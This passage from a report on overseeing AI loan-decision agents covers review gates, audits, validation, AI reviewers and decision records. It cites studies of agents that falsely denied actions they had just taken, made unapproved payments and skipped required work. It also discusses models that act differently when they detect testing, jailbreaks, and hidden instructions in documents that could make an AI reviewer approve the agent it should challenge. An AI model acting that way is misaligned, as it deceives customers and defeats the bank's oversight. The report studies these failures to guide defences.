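With a gate, the kind of human oversight an applicant gets depends on whether the file is referred. An officer approves or changes the decision on a referred file before it takes effect. For a file that passes, a person can at most monitor the agent and step in if something looks wrong. The OCC's framework recognises both arrangements, and according to Morrison Foerster, a monitor should have the practical ability to intervene as well as the authority. The choice between the two arrangements may depend on the consequences of a mistake, whether the bank can reverse it, and how many cases there are.

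If the hypothetical lender decides 60 applications an hour and 60% pass the gate, the agent makes an automatic decision every 100 seconds, which is too fast for a monitor to read the files. The monitor could still notice that refusals had jumped from 20% to 40% since the morning and suspend the agent. Monitoring is therefore useful against faults that affect many applicants, but it will almost never reveal a single misread pay slip.

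The bank can vary the threshold by outcome. For example, it could require an officer to sign off on every refusal, whatever the agent's confidence, and apply the confidence threshold only to approvals. This would protect applicants from automatic refusals, though a wrong approval can also harm a borrower who cannot afford the loan.

### How well reviewers correct AI recommendations

Having an officer approve recommendations is only useful if the officer notices when one is wrong. Most of the evidence from lending is about conventional algorithms, and the results are mixed.

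The largest study, *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), examined 18,490 small-business loans approved by 24 officers at a Chinese lender. An AI model recommended the terms of each loan, and an officer made the final decision after meeting the applicant for about half an hour. The officers' decisions earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, versus an estimated 12,109 yuan under the model's recommendations. But the officers reduced the value of about 43% of the loans. They did better when they used soft information, such as whether the borrower's family would help, and worse at peak hours and around national holidays.

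The average gain is weak evidence that officers catch mistakes. It came mainly from lending larger amounts, and Chen and colleagues had to assume that borrowers would have been just as likely to default under the model's recommended terms. The lender also kept no records of rejected applications, so the study cannot show how often officers wrongly rejected applicants.

Wang, Zhang and Lu's *The Power of Disagreement* (2025) reports a field experiment in which evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together and made better decisions than either did alone. Lu explains in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the improvement came from a fairly small number of well-chosen corrections, and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. Evaluators who saw the algorithm's reasons did not disagree much more often, but their corrections were better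 because they could spot reasons that contradicted each other.

A language model agent may not give officers this clue. If it misreads the invented applicant's pay slip, it can write a consistent explanation of why the debt ratio meets the limit. The officer would find the mistake only by opening the pay slip. A bank could help officers catch such mistakes by showing the original document next to each extracted figure.

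People may also be least useful on the cases a gate sends them. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with car loans in which an algorithm produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriters. The two performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans. Chen and colleagues attribute the algorithm's advantage partly to people's difficulty processing information in complex cases. When an agent's low confidence shows that it may be wrong, an officer may be wrong too, so the bank should measure officers' accuracy on the referred files before assuming that referral helps.

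Officers sometimes ignore a recommendation, which is not necessarily a sign of good oversight. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a loan or a job and chose one applicant from each pair. Some received no advice, some received advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and others received advice from a model that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had.

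Even when the model's advice clearly favoured one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one. Without advice they tended to favour women, but with the discriminatory model's advice they favoured men. Human review therefore did not prevent the model's bias from affecting the outcome, even though participants often ignored its advice. The loans in this experiment were small sums in a game, so real lending decisions could turn out differently.

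Deference was stronger in a study of tutoring decisions. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), when the AI suggested the wrong label, tutors who saw only that label were wrong 66% of the time, and members of the public 76%. People who received no suggestions made significantly fewer errors on the same questions. By contrast, in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing court judgments against defendants who had not responded caught most of the AI's mistakes. They generally did better than unaided reviewers or the AI alone.

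A more accurate agent can make human reviewers less careful. In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a formal model predicts that people have less reason to make an effort as AI improves, so a better system can produce worse combined results. A loan officer who finds one mistake in every hundred files may stop looking for them. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to help human overseers remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, known as automation bias. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), it is the only psychological bias the Act names.

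A bank can test its officers by adding files with known errors to their queue. If the officers correct only 12 of 40 planted errors, the bank has good evidence that approval is not working, whatever the override rate.

### Auditing the decisions nobody reviews

If the bank checked only the referred files, it would never find the 90 errors that pass the gate in the 1,000-file example, and it would lack the labelled high-confidence files it needs to update the threshold. Alves and Vermeersch therefore recommend that people review a share of high-confidence answers. The sample should be random, because staff who choose files that look suspicious will miss errors that look normal.

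The sample size depends on the claim the bank wants to support. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen files would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 299 files. About 300 audited files with no errors therefore support the claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of the automatic decisions are wrong. If the auditors find one error, they need about 475 files to support the same claim, and if they find two, about 630.

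An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% meets the 1% standard but would fail this test 78% of the time by having at least one error in 300 files. A bank that expects a few errors should plan for a larger sample from the start, since adding files until the result looks good would reduce the confidence below 95%.

An overall sample can also include too few files from small groups. If 50 of the 300 files came from self-employed applicants, finding no errors in those 50 would show only that the group's error rate was probably below 6%. To support the 1% claim for self-employed applicants, the bank would need about 300 of their files.

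Auditors should decide each file before they see the agent's answer. If seeing the answer first made them miss two out of three errors, a true error rate of 3% would look like 1%, and they would approve a gate that they should have rejected.

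## Effective challenge of an agent

Audits and officers' reviews can reveal an agent's wrong decisions, but the bank also needs someone who can get the agent changed. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve keeps SR 11-7's principle of effective challenge, which requires challengers to have expertise, independence and standing, and applies it throughout a model's life. The guidance excludes agents, but examiners will still ask banks how they challenge their agents, according to *regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker.

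### Expertise

An agent's validator needs to understand statistics and credit, as a scorecard's validator does, but also has to design tests for a language model and read the record of its actions. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, add that challengers must be able to find jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to break its restrictions. Nagaraj and Lee work at the Federal Reserve, but the views in the paper are their own.

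The vendor's engineers know the language model better than the bank's staff do, but they don't know the bank's workflow. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested four downloadable models on 156 customer-service cases at a simulated bank, changing only the software around each model. One model handled 94% of cases correctly when a second copy of it reviewed its actions, but only 82% when it had to search for the bank's policy instead of being given the full text. A vendor's test results can therefore be accurate but still poorly predict how the model will perform at the bank.

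Some failures appear only in runs with many steps. *Bank-World* (2026) tested agents on 50 banking tasks, with 1,600 attempts in total. The agents often reached an acceptable decision without doing the required work, and some made payments without matching approval.

The agent's account of its actions can also mislead. In 26% of the 287 runs in which the agent broke a rule in Huyut's experiment, it told the customer that it had not taken an action it had just taken. Typically, it cancelled a loan after the 14-day withdrawal period had ended. When the customer then asked for an exception, the agent replied that the period had expired and it could not cancel the loan. Huyut had scripted the customer's question, and its wording assumed a refusal, which may have encouraged the false reply. But anyone who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal, so validators have to check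 the log of actions.

Long records can cause errors too. When Huyut added 80 harmless entries of customer history, the share of runs that broke a rule rose from 9.6% to 11.1%. Validators should therefore test a lending agent on files as long as the real ones. They should also include cases where an applicant sends a corrected pay slip several days after the first, to see whether the agent keeps using the old income.

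### Independence

The Federal Reserve holds that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than the validators' place in the organisation. It also warns about conflicts of interest, such as different incentives for the groups that develop and validate models. A validator whose bonus depends on launching the agent by June has such a conflict regardless of whom they report to.

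Renting the language model can create further conflicts of interest. A vendor might supply the agent, the test cases and the software that grades the answers, or the consultants who built the workflow might offer to validate it. The Federal Reserve accepts outside help if the bank oversees it properly. The bank's validators should still write some of the test cases and keep them from the developers and the vendor, since anyone who knows the cases can adjust the agent until it passes them.

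Nagaraj and Lee also identify evaluation awareness as a problem, which they consider new to banking. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave well in the test and differently afterwards. They recommend realistic tests that the developers have not seen. At the invented lender, validators could send test files through the normal application system, in the same formats as real ones and with nothing to mark them as tests.

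### Standing

A bank's validator cannot make a vendor retrain its language model, but the bank decides whether to deploy the agent. Nagaraj and Lee interpret standing as the authority to block deployment. This authority has to come from the bank's policy, which should also let validators suspend an agent after launch if an update makes it worse.

The lending department will resist any restriction or suspension of the agent if it has already let its loan officers go. The validator's authority therefore depends partly on the bank keeping another way to decide loans.

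### Challenging the invented lender's agent

Suppose the invented lender wants its agent to decide personal loans without review. The validator starts by building a rival model. Ordinary code applies the 40% debt limit and the late-payment rule, and a simple scorecard, fitted to the lender's older loans, decides the applications that pass both. Staff enter the rival's income and debt figures by hand from the documents. If the rival used the figures the agent had extracted, it would repeat the agent's reading errors, and comparing the two would not reveal them.

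The validator runs the agent and a rival system on 1,000 past applications, and they disagree on 70. An experienced loan officer examines those files without knowing which system gave which answer. The officer finds that the agent was wrong on 45 and the rival on 15, and considers the other 10 debatable. The officer also checks a sample of the 930 files on which the systems agreed, because both could be wrong.

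This result already casts doubt on the project, because the lender would have made 30 fewer mistakes with the rival. The agent did better on 15 files, perhaps because it could use letters that the rival could not. The developers now have to show that they can keep that advantage and remove most of the 45 errors.

Next, the validator looks for patterns in the errors. Twenty of the 45 involve late payments made about a year before the application, and 15 involve self-employed applicants. The validator creates new files with late payments 11, 12 and 13 months old and finds that the agent often miscounts the months. Nagaraj and Lee advise challengers to look for easy, broad attacks instead of the most extreme ones. In lending, one such attack might be to submit only the pay slip that includes an annual bonus, which takes no technical skill.

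The validator then proposes limits on the agent's use. Code will count the late payments and calculate the debt ratio, officers will decide all applications from self-employed people, and the agent may recommend refusals but not send them. After the developers make these changes, the validator tests the agent on new files, since the developers have now seen the old ones.

The release software keeps the agent out of service until the validator approves it. The head of lending can appeal to the bank's risk committee but cannot overrule the validator. If the committee approves the agent anyway, it records its reasons and the validator's objections. Auditors can later compare those objections with the agent's errors.

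### Measuring what an AI reviewer adds

The validator could give some of this work to a second agent, which would read the developers' documents, run tests and draft findings. But a bank can easily overestimate how much the second agent contributes. If the bank also digitises its records and automates its standard tests at the same time, any increase in faults found over manual validation may be due entirely to the automated tests.

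*Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) proposes a protocol for distinguishing what an agent contributes from what automation alone would achieve. It does not yet include results for any language model. The protocol is written for an agent that helps validate a conventional scorecard, but it would also suit an agent that helps challenge another agent.

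The control is a complete validation workflow without a language model. Code runs a required set of tests on versioned records, and people approve the outcome. The bank first compares this workflow with manual validation to measure the gain from automation. It then freezes the workflow, adds an agent for one task and compares the results with and without the agent. The bank credits the agent with detecting a fault only if the fault is missing from the workflow's own report. If the agent explains a fault already in the report, the bank counts any staff time this saves separately.

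The protocol also penalises excessive caution and credulity. The test cases contain decoys, which are visible but harmless differences, such as the same value stored in another format. Scorers count the decoys that the agent reports as faults, the unnecessary tests and documents it requests, and the developers' false statements that it accepts. If the agent's output is missing or unusable, they count every fault in that case as missed. Two validators who did not write the cases score the output before anyone edits it.

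When the agent finds something that ordinary code could have caught, the bank adds a check for it to the workflow before the next round. The agent gets credit for the discovery once, and in later rounds it has to outperform the workflow with that check included.

Ahmadi Achachlouei tried the scoring on six versions of an invented scorecard, which contain five faults and 14 decoys. The workflow reported three of the faults, including a wrong weight that raises an applicant's score from 536 to 561, past the cutoff of 550. The workflow missed the other two. In one, the developer wrote in a note that the scorecard is well calibrated, although one group of borrowers had 45 defaults against a predicted 20. In the other, the developer supplied no evidence of how using applicants' districts affects different groups.

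Five scripted reviewers stood in for agents. One gives the ideal answers, and the others each follow a simple bad habit.

| Scripted reviewer | Cases correct, ignoring the control | Faults found beyond the control | Decoys reported as faults | Unnecessary actions | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 14 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Repeats the workflow's report | 4 of 6 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 14 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
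| Escalates every case | 4 of 6 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 14 | 12 | 0 of 3 |
| Reports every difference | 4 of 6 | 0 of 2 | 9 of 14 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Believes the developer | 4 of 6 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 14 | 0 | 3 of 3 |

A bank that ignored the control would rate the four flawed reviewers equally, crediting each with finding three of the five faults, and the workflow had already reported all three. Ahmadi Achachlouei then added a calibration check for each group of borrowers to the workflow. The reviewer that repeats the workflow's report then got five cases right instead of four, although its behaviour had not changed. These results show that the scoring can distinguish habits its designer had in mind, but they are not evidence about how real agents behave.

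Earlier versions of the test system passed all their own checks despite nine defects. One defect was that the program comparing the two implementations of the scorecard never ran the one under test, so every comparison passed. Another was that the wording of the records hinted at the answer. Ahmadi Achachlouei fixed these defects, but three reworded hints still passed all 64 current checks, so a person has to read the test cases for hints.

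A proposed pilot would use 12 private families of cases, each in two versions, for a total of 24 outputs. The pilot would fail if fewer than 20 outputs were complete or if the median output took more than 30 minutes to score. It could not show that an agent is safe, because an agent with no failures in 12 independent families could still have a true failure rate of up to about 22%, at 95% confidence.

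The agent also has to pay for itself. Ahmadi Achachlouei calculates the staff hours it must save in each validation as

break-even hours = (fixed cost / number of validations + other cost per validation) / hourly staff cost

If the fixed cost is $100,000, other costs are $100 per validation and staff cost $150 an hour, the agent has to save more than 67 hours per validation to break even when the bank carries out 10 validations, but only 14 hours when it carries out 50. A lender with one scorecard and one agent would probably do better to spend the money on the automated tests.

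### Why a second model may miss the same errors

Banks could also use a second language model to check the lending agent's decisions. It would catch most of the agent's mistakes if the two models' errors were unrelated, but language models often make similar mistakes because they learn from similar text. If the second model is part of the same workflow, it may also receive the agent's extracted figures and explanation. If the agent extracted the wrong income, the second model may then use the same wrong figure.

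*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. Replacing two models with more accurate ones may therefore reduce their errors but increase the share they have in common.

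Adding models does not necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A bank would therefore do better to have a person review the file when models disagree than to let the majority decide.

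Forecasts show a similar pattern, which matters if the agent estimates the chance of default. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, although that comes from earlier research. For three equally accurate forecasters, the squared error of their average forecast, relative to that of one forecaster, is

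(1 + 2 × correlation) / 3

At a correlation of 0.77, averaging three models reduces the squared error by only 15%. At 0.2, it would fall by 53%.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested language models as reviewers on 30 documents, including computer code, tutorials and presentation scripts, that contained 150 planted errors. According to the run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the documents. Two fresh reviews by that model together found 64 of the errors. One review by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85 and missed 65. If the two models' misses had been unrelated, they would have found about 96.

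The second model's ability may matter more than which company made it. On the documents where all the reviews worked, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of the 145 planted errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. A cheaper model from Google did no better than the original model reviewing its own work. The exact counts are uncertain because software matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors and nobody checked the matches by hand.

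### Models that judge their own work

Models also tend to rate their own output too generously. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the quality justified, and also favoured other models from the same family. The effect was small, and Llama 3 8B had the opposite bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions, every model ranked its own answer higher than outside models ranked it, even when the author's name was hidden.

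Shared errors cause a similar distortion, even without favouritism. Kim and colleagues point out that a model used as a judge will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself. In their data, judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. A bank that uses an AI judge to estimate its agent's accuracy should therefore compare the judge's marks with staff marks on a sample of files.

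A reviewer that uses the same model as the agent can still be a useful control. In Huyut's experiment, it reduced the share of runs that broke a rule from 9.6% to 6.4%, without making the agent refuse more requests that the policy allowed. Correct handling of disputed payments rose from 69% to 88%, but agents handled requests to withdraw from a loan correctly 67% of the time with or without the reviewer. Huyut suggests that the reviewer miscounted the days in the same way as the agent.

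The fictional lender's rule on late payments in the past year also requires counting dates, so a second copy of the agent's model might confirm the agent's mistakes. Huyut recommends ordinary code for such rules. Stronger models, or ones that reason before they answer, might count better than the mid-sized models in this test.

### What AI reviewers do better

The best argument for AI reviewers is that they can test far more cases than people can. If an agent mishandles one file in 500, a validator must review about 1,500 files to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. At 15 minutes a file, that would take one person 47 working days, while a language model could read the same files in hours.

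A reviewer can also find errors that the same model made earlier. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains that the reviewer can concentrate on a single claim, look up its source again, repeat a calculation, or compare several attempts at the same task and investigate where they differ. The reviewer will still miss an error if it never examines the claim or if the evidence cannot settle the question.

Testing an agent on many files helps most when the correct answers do not depend on a language model's judgment. Code could generate an applicant's income, debts and late-payment dates, and work out the correct decision from the policy. A language model would then write pay slips, bank statements and letters containing those facts. The validator could produce thousands of files this way and grade the agent's decisions with code. Errors shared by the agent's model and the model that wrote the documents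 would not affect the grading, provided that code or staff check the documents contain the right facts. The invented documents will probably be tidier than real ones, so the validator also needs real files.

Where the policy calls for judgment, code cannot determine the right answer, and thousands of AI reviews may all repeat the same mistake. For these cases, a smaller number of files that people have examined carefully is better evidence.

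### Keeping the challenge independent

A bank can use AI reviewers extensively and still keep the challenge independent if it divides the work appropriately. The invented lender might divide it as follows.

| Task | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| Choose the tests and keep the answers secret | Validators outside the lending department |
| Check dates, ratios and fixed limits | Ordinary code |
| Write large numbers of test files | A language model, using facts chosen by code |
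| Look for errors in reading and judgment | A capable model from another vendor |
| Settle disagreements and check a sample of agreed cases | People who decide before they see the models' answers |
| Approve, restrict or block the agent | A named validator, with appeal to the risk committee |
| Check that the process works | Internal audit |

The second vendor's model should receive the applicant's documents but not the agent's explanation, because the explanation could lead it to the same conclusion. Song found only a small, statistically insignificant benefit from starting a fresh session with the same model, so withholding the explanation cannot replace changing vendors. The bank should also confirm that the two products do not rely on the same underlying model. Nagaraj and Lee treat agents that share a model as likely to fail together and give no credit for having several of them.

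Validators can test the AI reviewer with planted errors, as they would test loan officers. Some should be errors the lending agent has made, because a similar model is most likely to miss those. If the reviewer finds 90% of invented errors but only 40% of the agent's real ones, the 40% is the better measure of its usefulness.

An AI reviewer should only propose findings. Ahmadi Achachlouei's design does not let an AI reviewer skip a required test, set the severity of a fault or approve a model. Without that restriction, hidden instructions in a developer's documents could cause the reviewer to approve the agent it was supposed to challenge.

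A small lender may have nobody who can do all this. It could hire outside validators who have no business ties to the vendor, and ask loan officers who do not work with the agent to judge the disputed files. If it cannot find anyone able to challenge an agent that decides loans, it can limit the agent to preparing files for its officers.

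## Documentation and records of individual decisions

A validator who challenges a lending agent, or an auditor who later checks its decisions, needs two kinds of records. System documentation describes the agent, including its purpose, limits, the tests it passed and who approved it. A decision trace records what happened in one case, such as the refusal of a loan application.

Anyone with a scorecard's points table can recalculate an applicant's score. An agent may take different steps each time it reads a file, so its documentation cannot show how it reached a particular decision. If the bank does not record those steps at the time, it may never recover them.

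### Documenting the system

In SR 11-7, the OCC (2011) wrote that model risk management would be ineffective without adequate documentation, which had to let someone unfamiliar with a model understand it. Developers had to keep the documentation current, and business staff had to record why they chose the model. The OCC told banks to give people incentives to document models, because those who know a model well may see little value in writing about it. For a vendor's model, the bank had to obtain enough documentation of the vendor's approach to validate the model.

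The documentation section of SR 26-2 has only two sentences. In it, the Federal Reserve says that adequate documentation "helps to support" model risk management and lists benefits such as continuity of operations and tracking recommendations and exceptions. It drops the earlier standard that documentation be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it works. SR 26-2 excludes agents, so even this shorter text applies to them only by analogy.

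The OCC's examiner framework applies to agents, and its assurance pillar includes documentation and auditability. System documentation alone would be weak evidence that controls keep working, because it describes what the bank intended the agent to do. An auditor checking whether officers approved every refusal has to look at records of individual refusals.

The old standard is still useful for a bank. The invented lender could give its documentation and 20 test files to a loan officer who has never used the agent, and ask the officer to predict each decision. An officer given a scorecard's documentation should get all 20 right. The agent's documentation should let the officer predict the cases that the fixed rules settle, but the officer would partly have to guess how the agent treats a gap in employment. Writing more about the language model would not fix this, but the bank can document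 how the agent behaved on such files in testing and which kinds of file it does not let the agent decide.

### What a decision trace should contain

For the invented refusal, a trace would need at least the following.

| Item | In the invented case | What a reader could not tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Source documents | The application and pay slips as the applicant sent them | Whether $5,200 was the right income |
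| Versions | The language model, scorecard, retrieval index and software in use, with their settings | Which validation results apply |
| Instructions | The full text the model received | Whether the bank told the agent to treat late payments as grounds for refusal |
| Retrieved policy passages | The 40% debt limit and the late-payment rule, word for word | Whether the agent had the current policy |
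| Tool calls and results | The request for the bureau report and the report itself; $2,236 / $5,200 = 43% | Whether the agent checked the right person's credit history |
| Output | The refusal and any reasoning the agent wrote | What the agent recommended |
| Confidence | 92% as stated, any recalibrated figure, and the threshold for review | Why the file did or did not go to an officer |
| Human action | The officer's name, the time, the documents opened and any change | Whether anyone reviewed the refusal |

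The bank should store a copy of what the agent saw, not a link to it. If the bank later raised its debt limit to 45%, someone who followed a link to "the lending policy" would find that a ratio of 43% was acceptable and might conclude that the agent had been wrong to treat it as too high. A link to a credit report has the same problem because the report changes whenever lenders send in new information.

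Thousands of decisions may share the same instructions, so the lender can store each version once instead of copying it into every trace. Each trace can then refer to the version by a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the text. The lender still has to keep the text, because a fingerprint shows whether the instructions have changed, but nobody can reconstruct the earlier instructions from it.

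The entry for human action needs to include when the officer opened the file, which documents they viewed, and when they approved the decision. If an officer approved the refusal nine seconds after opening the file and never opened the pay slip, the trace would show that they could not have checked the income, even though the bank's system documentation might state that officers review every refusal.

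Detailed traces also create a new store of sensitive information. An applicant's bank statements, for example, can reveal medical bills or church donations. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework suggests that data governance may cover the data an agent creates, including prompts, outputs and logs, and that privacy controls may address data minimisation and deletion. The lender should therefore restrict who can read the traces and set a date for deleting them, no earlier than the law allows.

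### How long lenders must keep records

Regulation B, the federal fair-lending rule, also requires lenders to keep records. As it stood in April 2026, before that summer's amendments took effect, the CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention* required a lender to keep an application for 25 months after notifying the applicant of its decision. For business credit, the period was generally 12 months. If the business had more than $1 million in revenue the previous year, the lender had to keep the records for at least 60 days, or for 12 months if the business asked in writing within those 60 days for the reasons for the decision or for the records to be kept. A lender that knows it is under investigation for a violation has to keep the records until the matter ends.

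If the invented lender refused the applicant on December 10, 2026, it would have to keep the file until January 10, 2029. The file includes the notice of the decision, the statement of specific reasons, and any other "written or recorded information used in evaluating the application". The bureau report and the figures the agent extracted clearly belong in the last category. The agent's written reasoning probably does too if the agent wrote it before deciding, since the model used that text to produce the decision. The regulation requires the lender to keep what it has recorded, but this section does not require it to record every step an agent takes. A lender with poor logs might therefore comply with the section and still be unable to explain a refusal.

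Some automated decisions require fewer records. *Comment for 1002.12*, the CFPB's official interpretation, allows a lender that enters items from a written application into a computer system to keep only the information it entered, provided the system decides mechanically using only those items. This description fits a scorecard well but fits an agent in the decider role badly, because the agent may also read letters and bank statements and does not apply a fixed formula.

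The extractor role is a harder case because the agent chooses what to enter, even though a scorecard then makes the decision mechanically. If the agent misread the pay slip and entered $5,600, a lender that kept only that number would have destroyed the evidence of the mistake. The lender should keep the pay slip even if the interpretation doesn't require it.

The CFPB also lets lenders use computer copies, and a lender does not need to keep a paper document if its system can regenerate all the pertinent information in a timely manner. This works for a refusal letter that software fills in from stored fields. But rerunning the agent would be a poor way to regenerate its reasoning, because the new text might differ from the original.

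Traces may contain information that a lender is not allowed to use, such as an applicant's religion. The CFPB permits lenders to keep such information if, for example, the applicant supplied it without being specifically asked. But the trace will show that the agent had the information when it made the decision, and the lender may have to show that the information did not affect the decision.

Lenders also have to keep records of self-tests for 25 months, covering the method, the results and any corrective action. Regulation B's definition of a self-test might include the matched-name tests described earlier.

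A lender may want to keep its traces longer than the 25 months the law requires. A three-year loan can default after that, and the validator would then need the trace to find out what the agent misjudged.

### Reconstructing a decision and reproducing it

A bank reconstructs a decision by establishing from its records what happened, and reproduces it by running the system again and getting the same result. A bank that can do one for a scorecard can usually do the other. If an agent refuses a loan, a complete trace allows the bank to reconstruct the refusal, but running the agent again might produce an approval.

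Randomness in choosing words is one reason outputs can differ. Even at temperature zero, the rounding differences described earlier can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) explains that for models hosted by a vendor, fixing the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, does not guarantee identical outputs either. Many large models send each piece of text through only some of their internal components, and this routing can vary. The vendor may also update its systems without changing the version name.

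The tools cause further differences between the replay and the original run. A new bureau report may show a third late payment, so the software should return the stored report instead. But if the agent requests something it did not request originally, such as a second month's bank statement, the trace has no stored answer, and the replay has to stop or use new information.

The vendor may also have retired the language model by January 2029, in which case the bank cannot replay the decision. A bank that runs a downloadable model on its own computers can keep the old version, though a replay still may not match the original.

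Replays can still be useful as a test of whether the agent repeats its decision on a given file. If 19 of 20 replays refuse the applicant, the original refusal was typical of the agent. If only 2 of 20 do, the applicant was probably unlucky, and the bank should have an officer look at the file again. Because replays only show how the agent tends to decide, the trace remains the evidence of what it did in the original run.

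### Whether the agent's reasoning is a record of why it decided

Many agents write out their reasoning. For the invented applicant, an agent might plausibly explain that it refused the application because the debt ratio is 43%, above the 40% limit, and there are two recent late payments. Whether a bank can file this explanation as the reason for the decision depends on its faithfulness, meaning how closely it reflects what actually produced the decision.

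A language model writes from beginning to end, so an explanation that comes after the word "refuse" cannot have caused the model to write that word. Reasoning that comes before the decision can affect it, because that reasoning is part of the model's input by then. But the rest of the file is also part of the input, and the decision may depend on something there that the reasoning leaves out.

An agent's account can also be plainly false, as when agents in Huyut's simulated bank denied actions they had just taken. A log of tool calls reveals such errors, but no log entry directly shows which facts led the model to favor refusal.

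A validator can look for omissions by changing one fact and counting how often it appears in the agent's reasoning. Suppose a file passes both of the lender's fixed rules, so the decision depends on judgment, and the agent refuses it in 20 of 100 runs. The validator then changes only the name of the applicant's college, and the agent refuses it in 50 of 100 runs, so the change caused about 30 of those refusals. If the college appears in the reasoning for only 6 of the 50, then at least 24 of the 30, or 80%, had reasoning that omitted a decisive factor. The 30 is an estimate, but even if the true number were 18, near the bottom of the margin of error, the share would be at least two thirds.

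This test can reveal an influence only if the validator thinks of the right fact to change. It also measures the agent's general behaviour, so the validator could conclude that the college may well have affected a particular past refusal, but could not confirm it.

The validator can also test whether the agent uses the reasoning it writes. In a file where debt is the only ground for refusal, the validator stops the agent after it writes the debt ratio as "43%", changes this to "38%", and lets it continue. If the agent now approves the loan, the written ratio affected the decision. If it still refuses, it may have gone back to the original figures, or the written reasoning may have had little effect on the decision. The invented applicant's file would be a poor choice for this test because the two late payments would justify a refusal whatever the ratio was.

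Banks should keep the agent's written reasoning because it helps reviewers decide what to check. If it gives the applicant's income as $5,600, for example, a reviewer can compare that figure with the pay slip and find any mistake. But the written reasoning may not reflect why the agent made its decision, so the bank should not label it "reason for decision" in its records without further testing.

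### Checking the claims in a record

Kadaboina proposes Pramana, a standard format for recording an agent's claims so that an auditor can check them later. The name is a term from classical Indian philosophy for a means of gaining valid knowledge. The table applies the format's four types of claim to the invented lender.

| Type of claim | Example | How the software checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The bureau report shows two late payments | Fetch the stored report and compare the field |
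| Citation | The policy refuses applicants with debt payments above 40% of income | Fetch the policy and compare the quoted words |
| Inference | 43% is above 40%, so the policy requires refusal | Repeat the inference from the recorded premises |
| Analogy | This file resembles earlier ones that ended in default | Recalculate the similarity |

Each check ends in "verified", "rejected" or "unverifiable". The first two types of check need no AI judgment, so the same claim and source always give the same result. Checking an inference is equally repeatable if ordinary code does it, which would be easy for the 40% limit. If a language model checks the inference, the auditor can see its original answer and run the check again, but may get a different result.

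The record also contains a fingerprint of each source. If the policy has changed since the decision, its fingerprint no longer matches and the software rejects the claim. A refusal correctly based on last year's policy would therefore fail the check unless the lender had kept that version where the software could find it.

The check for analogies is the weakest. If the agent records no similarity score, the software marks the claim as verified as long as it can calculate any score, even a very low one. Kadaboina recommends that regulated firms reject results without a score.

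The evidence for Pramana is about whether its design is consistent. Kadaboina used a program to check all 38,563 states that three simplified versions of the process could reach, and none broke the rules, such as the rule against showing someone a claim with no record that it had been verified. The software also passed 84 tests. A pilot with 100 programming problems examined an alternative in which several language models judge an answer. The share of correct answers they rejected differed by about 40 percentage points between two sets of problems, perhaps because the reference solutions in one set were worse. Kadaboina acknowledges that the pilot does not validate Pramana, and none of this work tested it on loan decisions.

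Kadaboina also claims that SR 11-7 and several other rules require a record of each decision that an auditor can re-execute. The documentation section of SR 11-7 contains no such requirement. A lender might have good reasons to adopt a format like Pramana, but US model risk guidance does not require it to.

In lending, the measurement check depends on where the stored figure came from. A credit bureau sends its data in labelled fields, which software can compare exactly. A pay slip is often a scanned image that a person or program has to read first. If the agent misreads the income as $5,600 and saves that number in the income field, a later check against the field will confirm the wrong income. The lender would have to compare the claim with an independent source, such as figures sent directly by the employer. Pramana also does not prevent an applicant from submitting a forged pay slip,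 because it assumes the sources are honest.

A record may not explain a decision even if every claim in it is true. Suppose the agent would have refused the invented applicant because of the college on the application, whatever the debt ratio. Its record could still state that the ratio was 43%, the limit was 40% and there were two late payments. The software would verify all three claims, and the policy would support the refusal. Kadaboina states that Pramana checks the record of a decision and not the judgment behind it, such as whether an applicant is creditworthy. It can confirm that the cited rule leads to refusal on the recorded facts, but not that the agent refused because of that rule.

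## What the law requires when credit is refused

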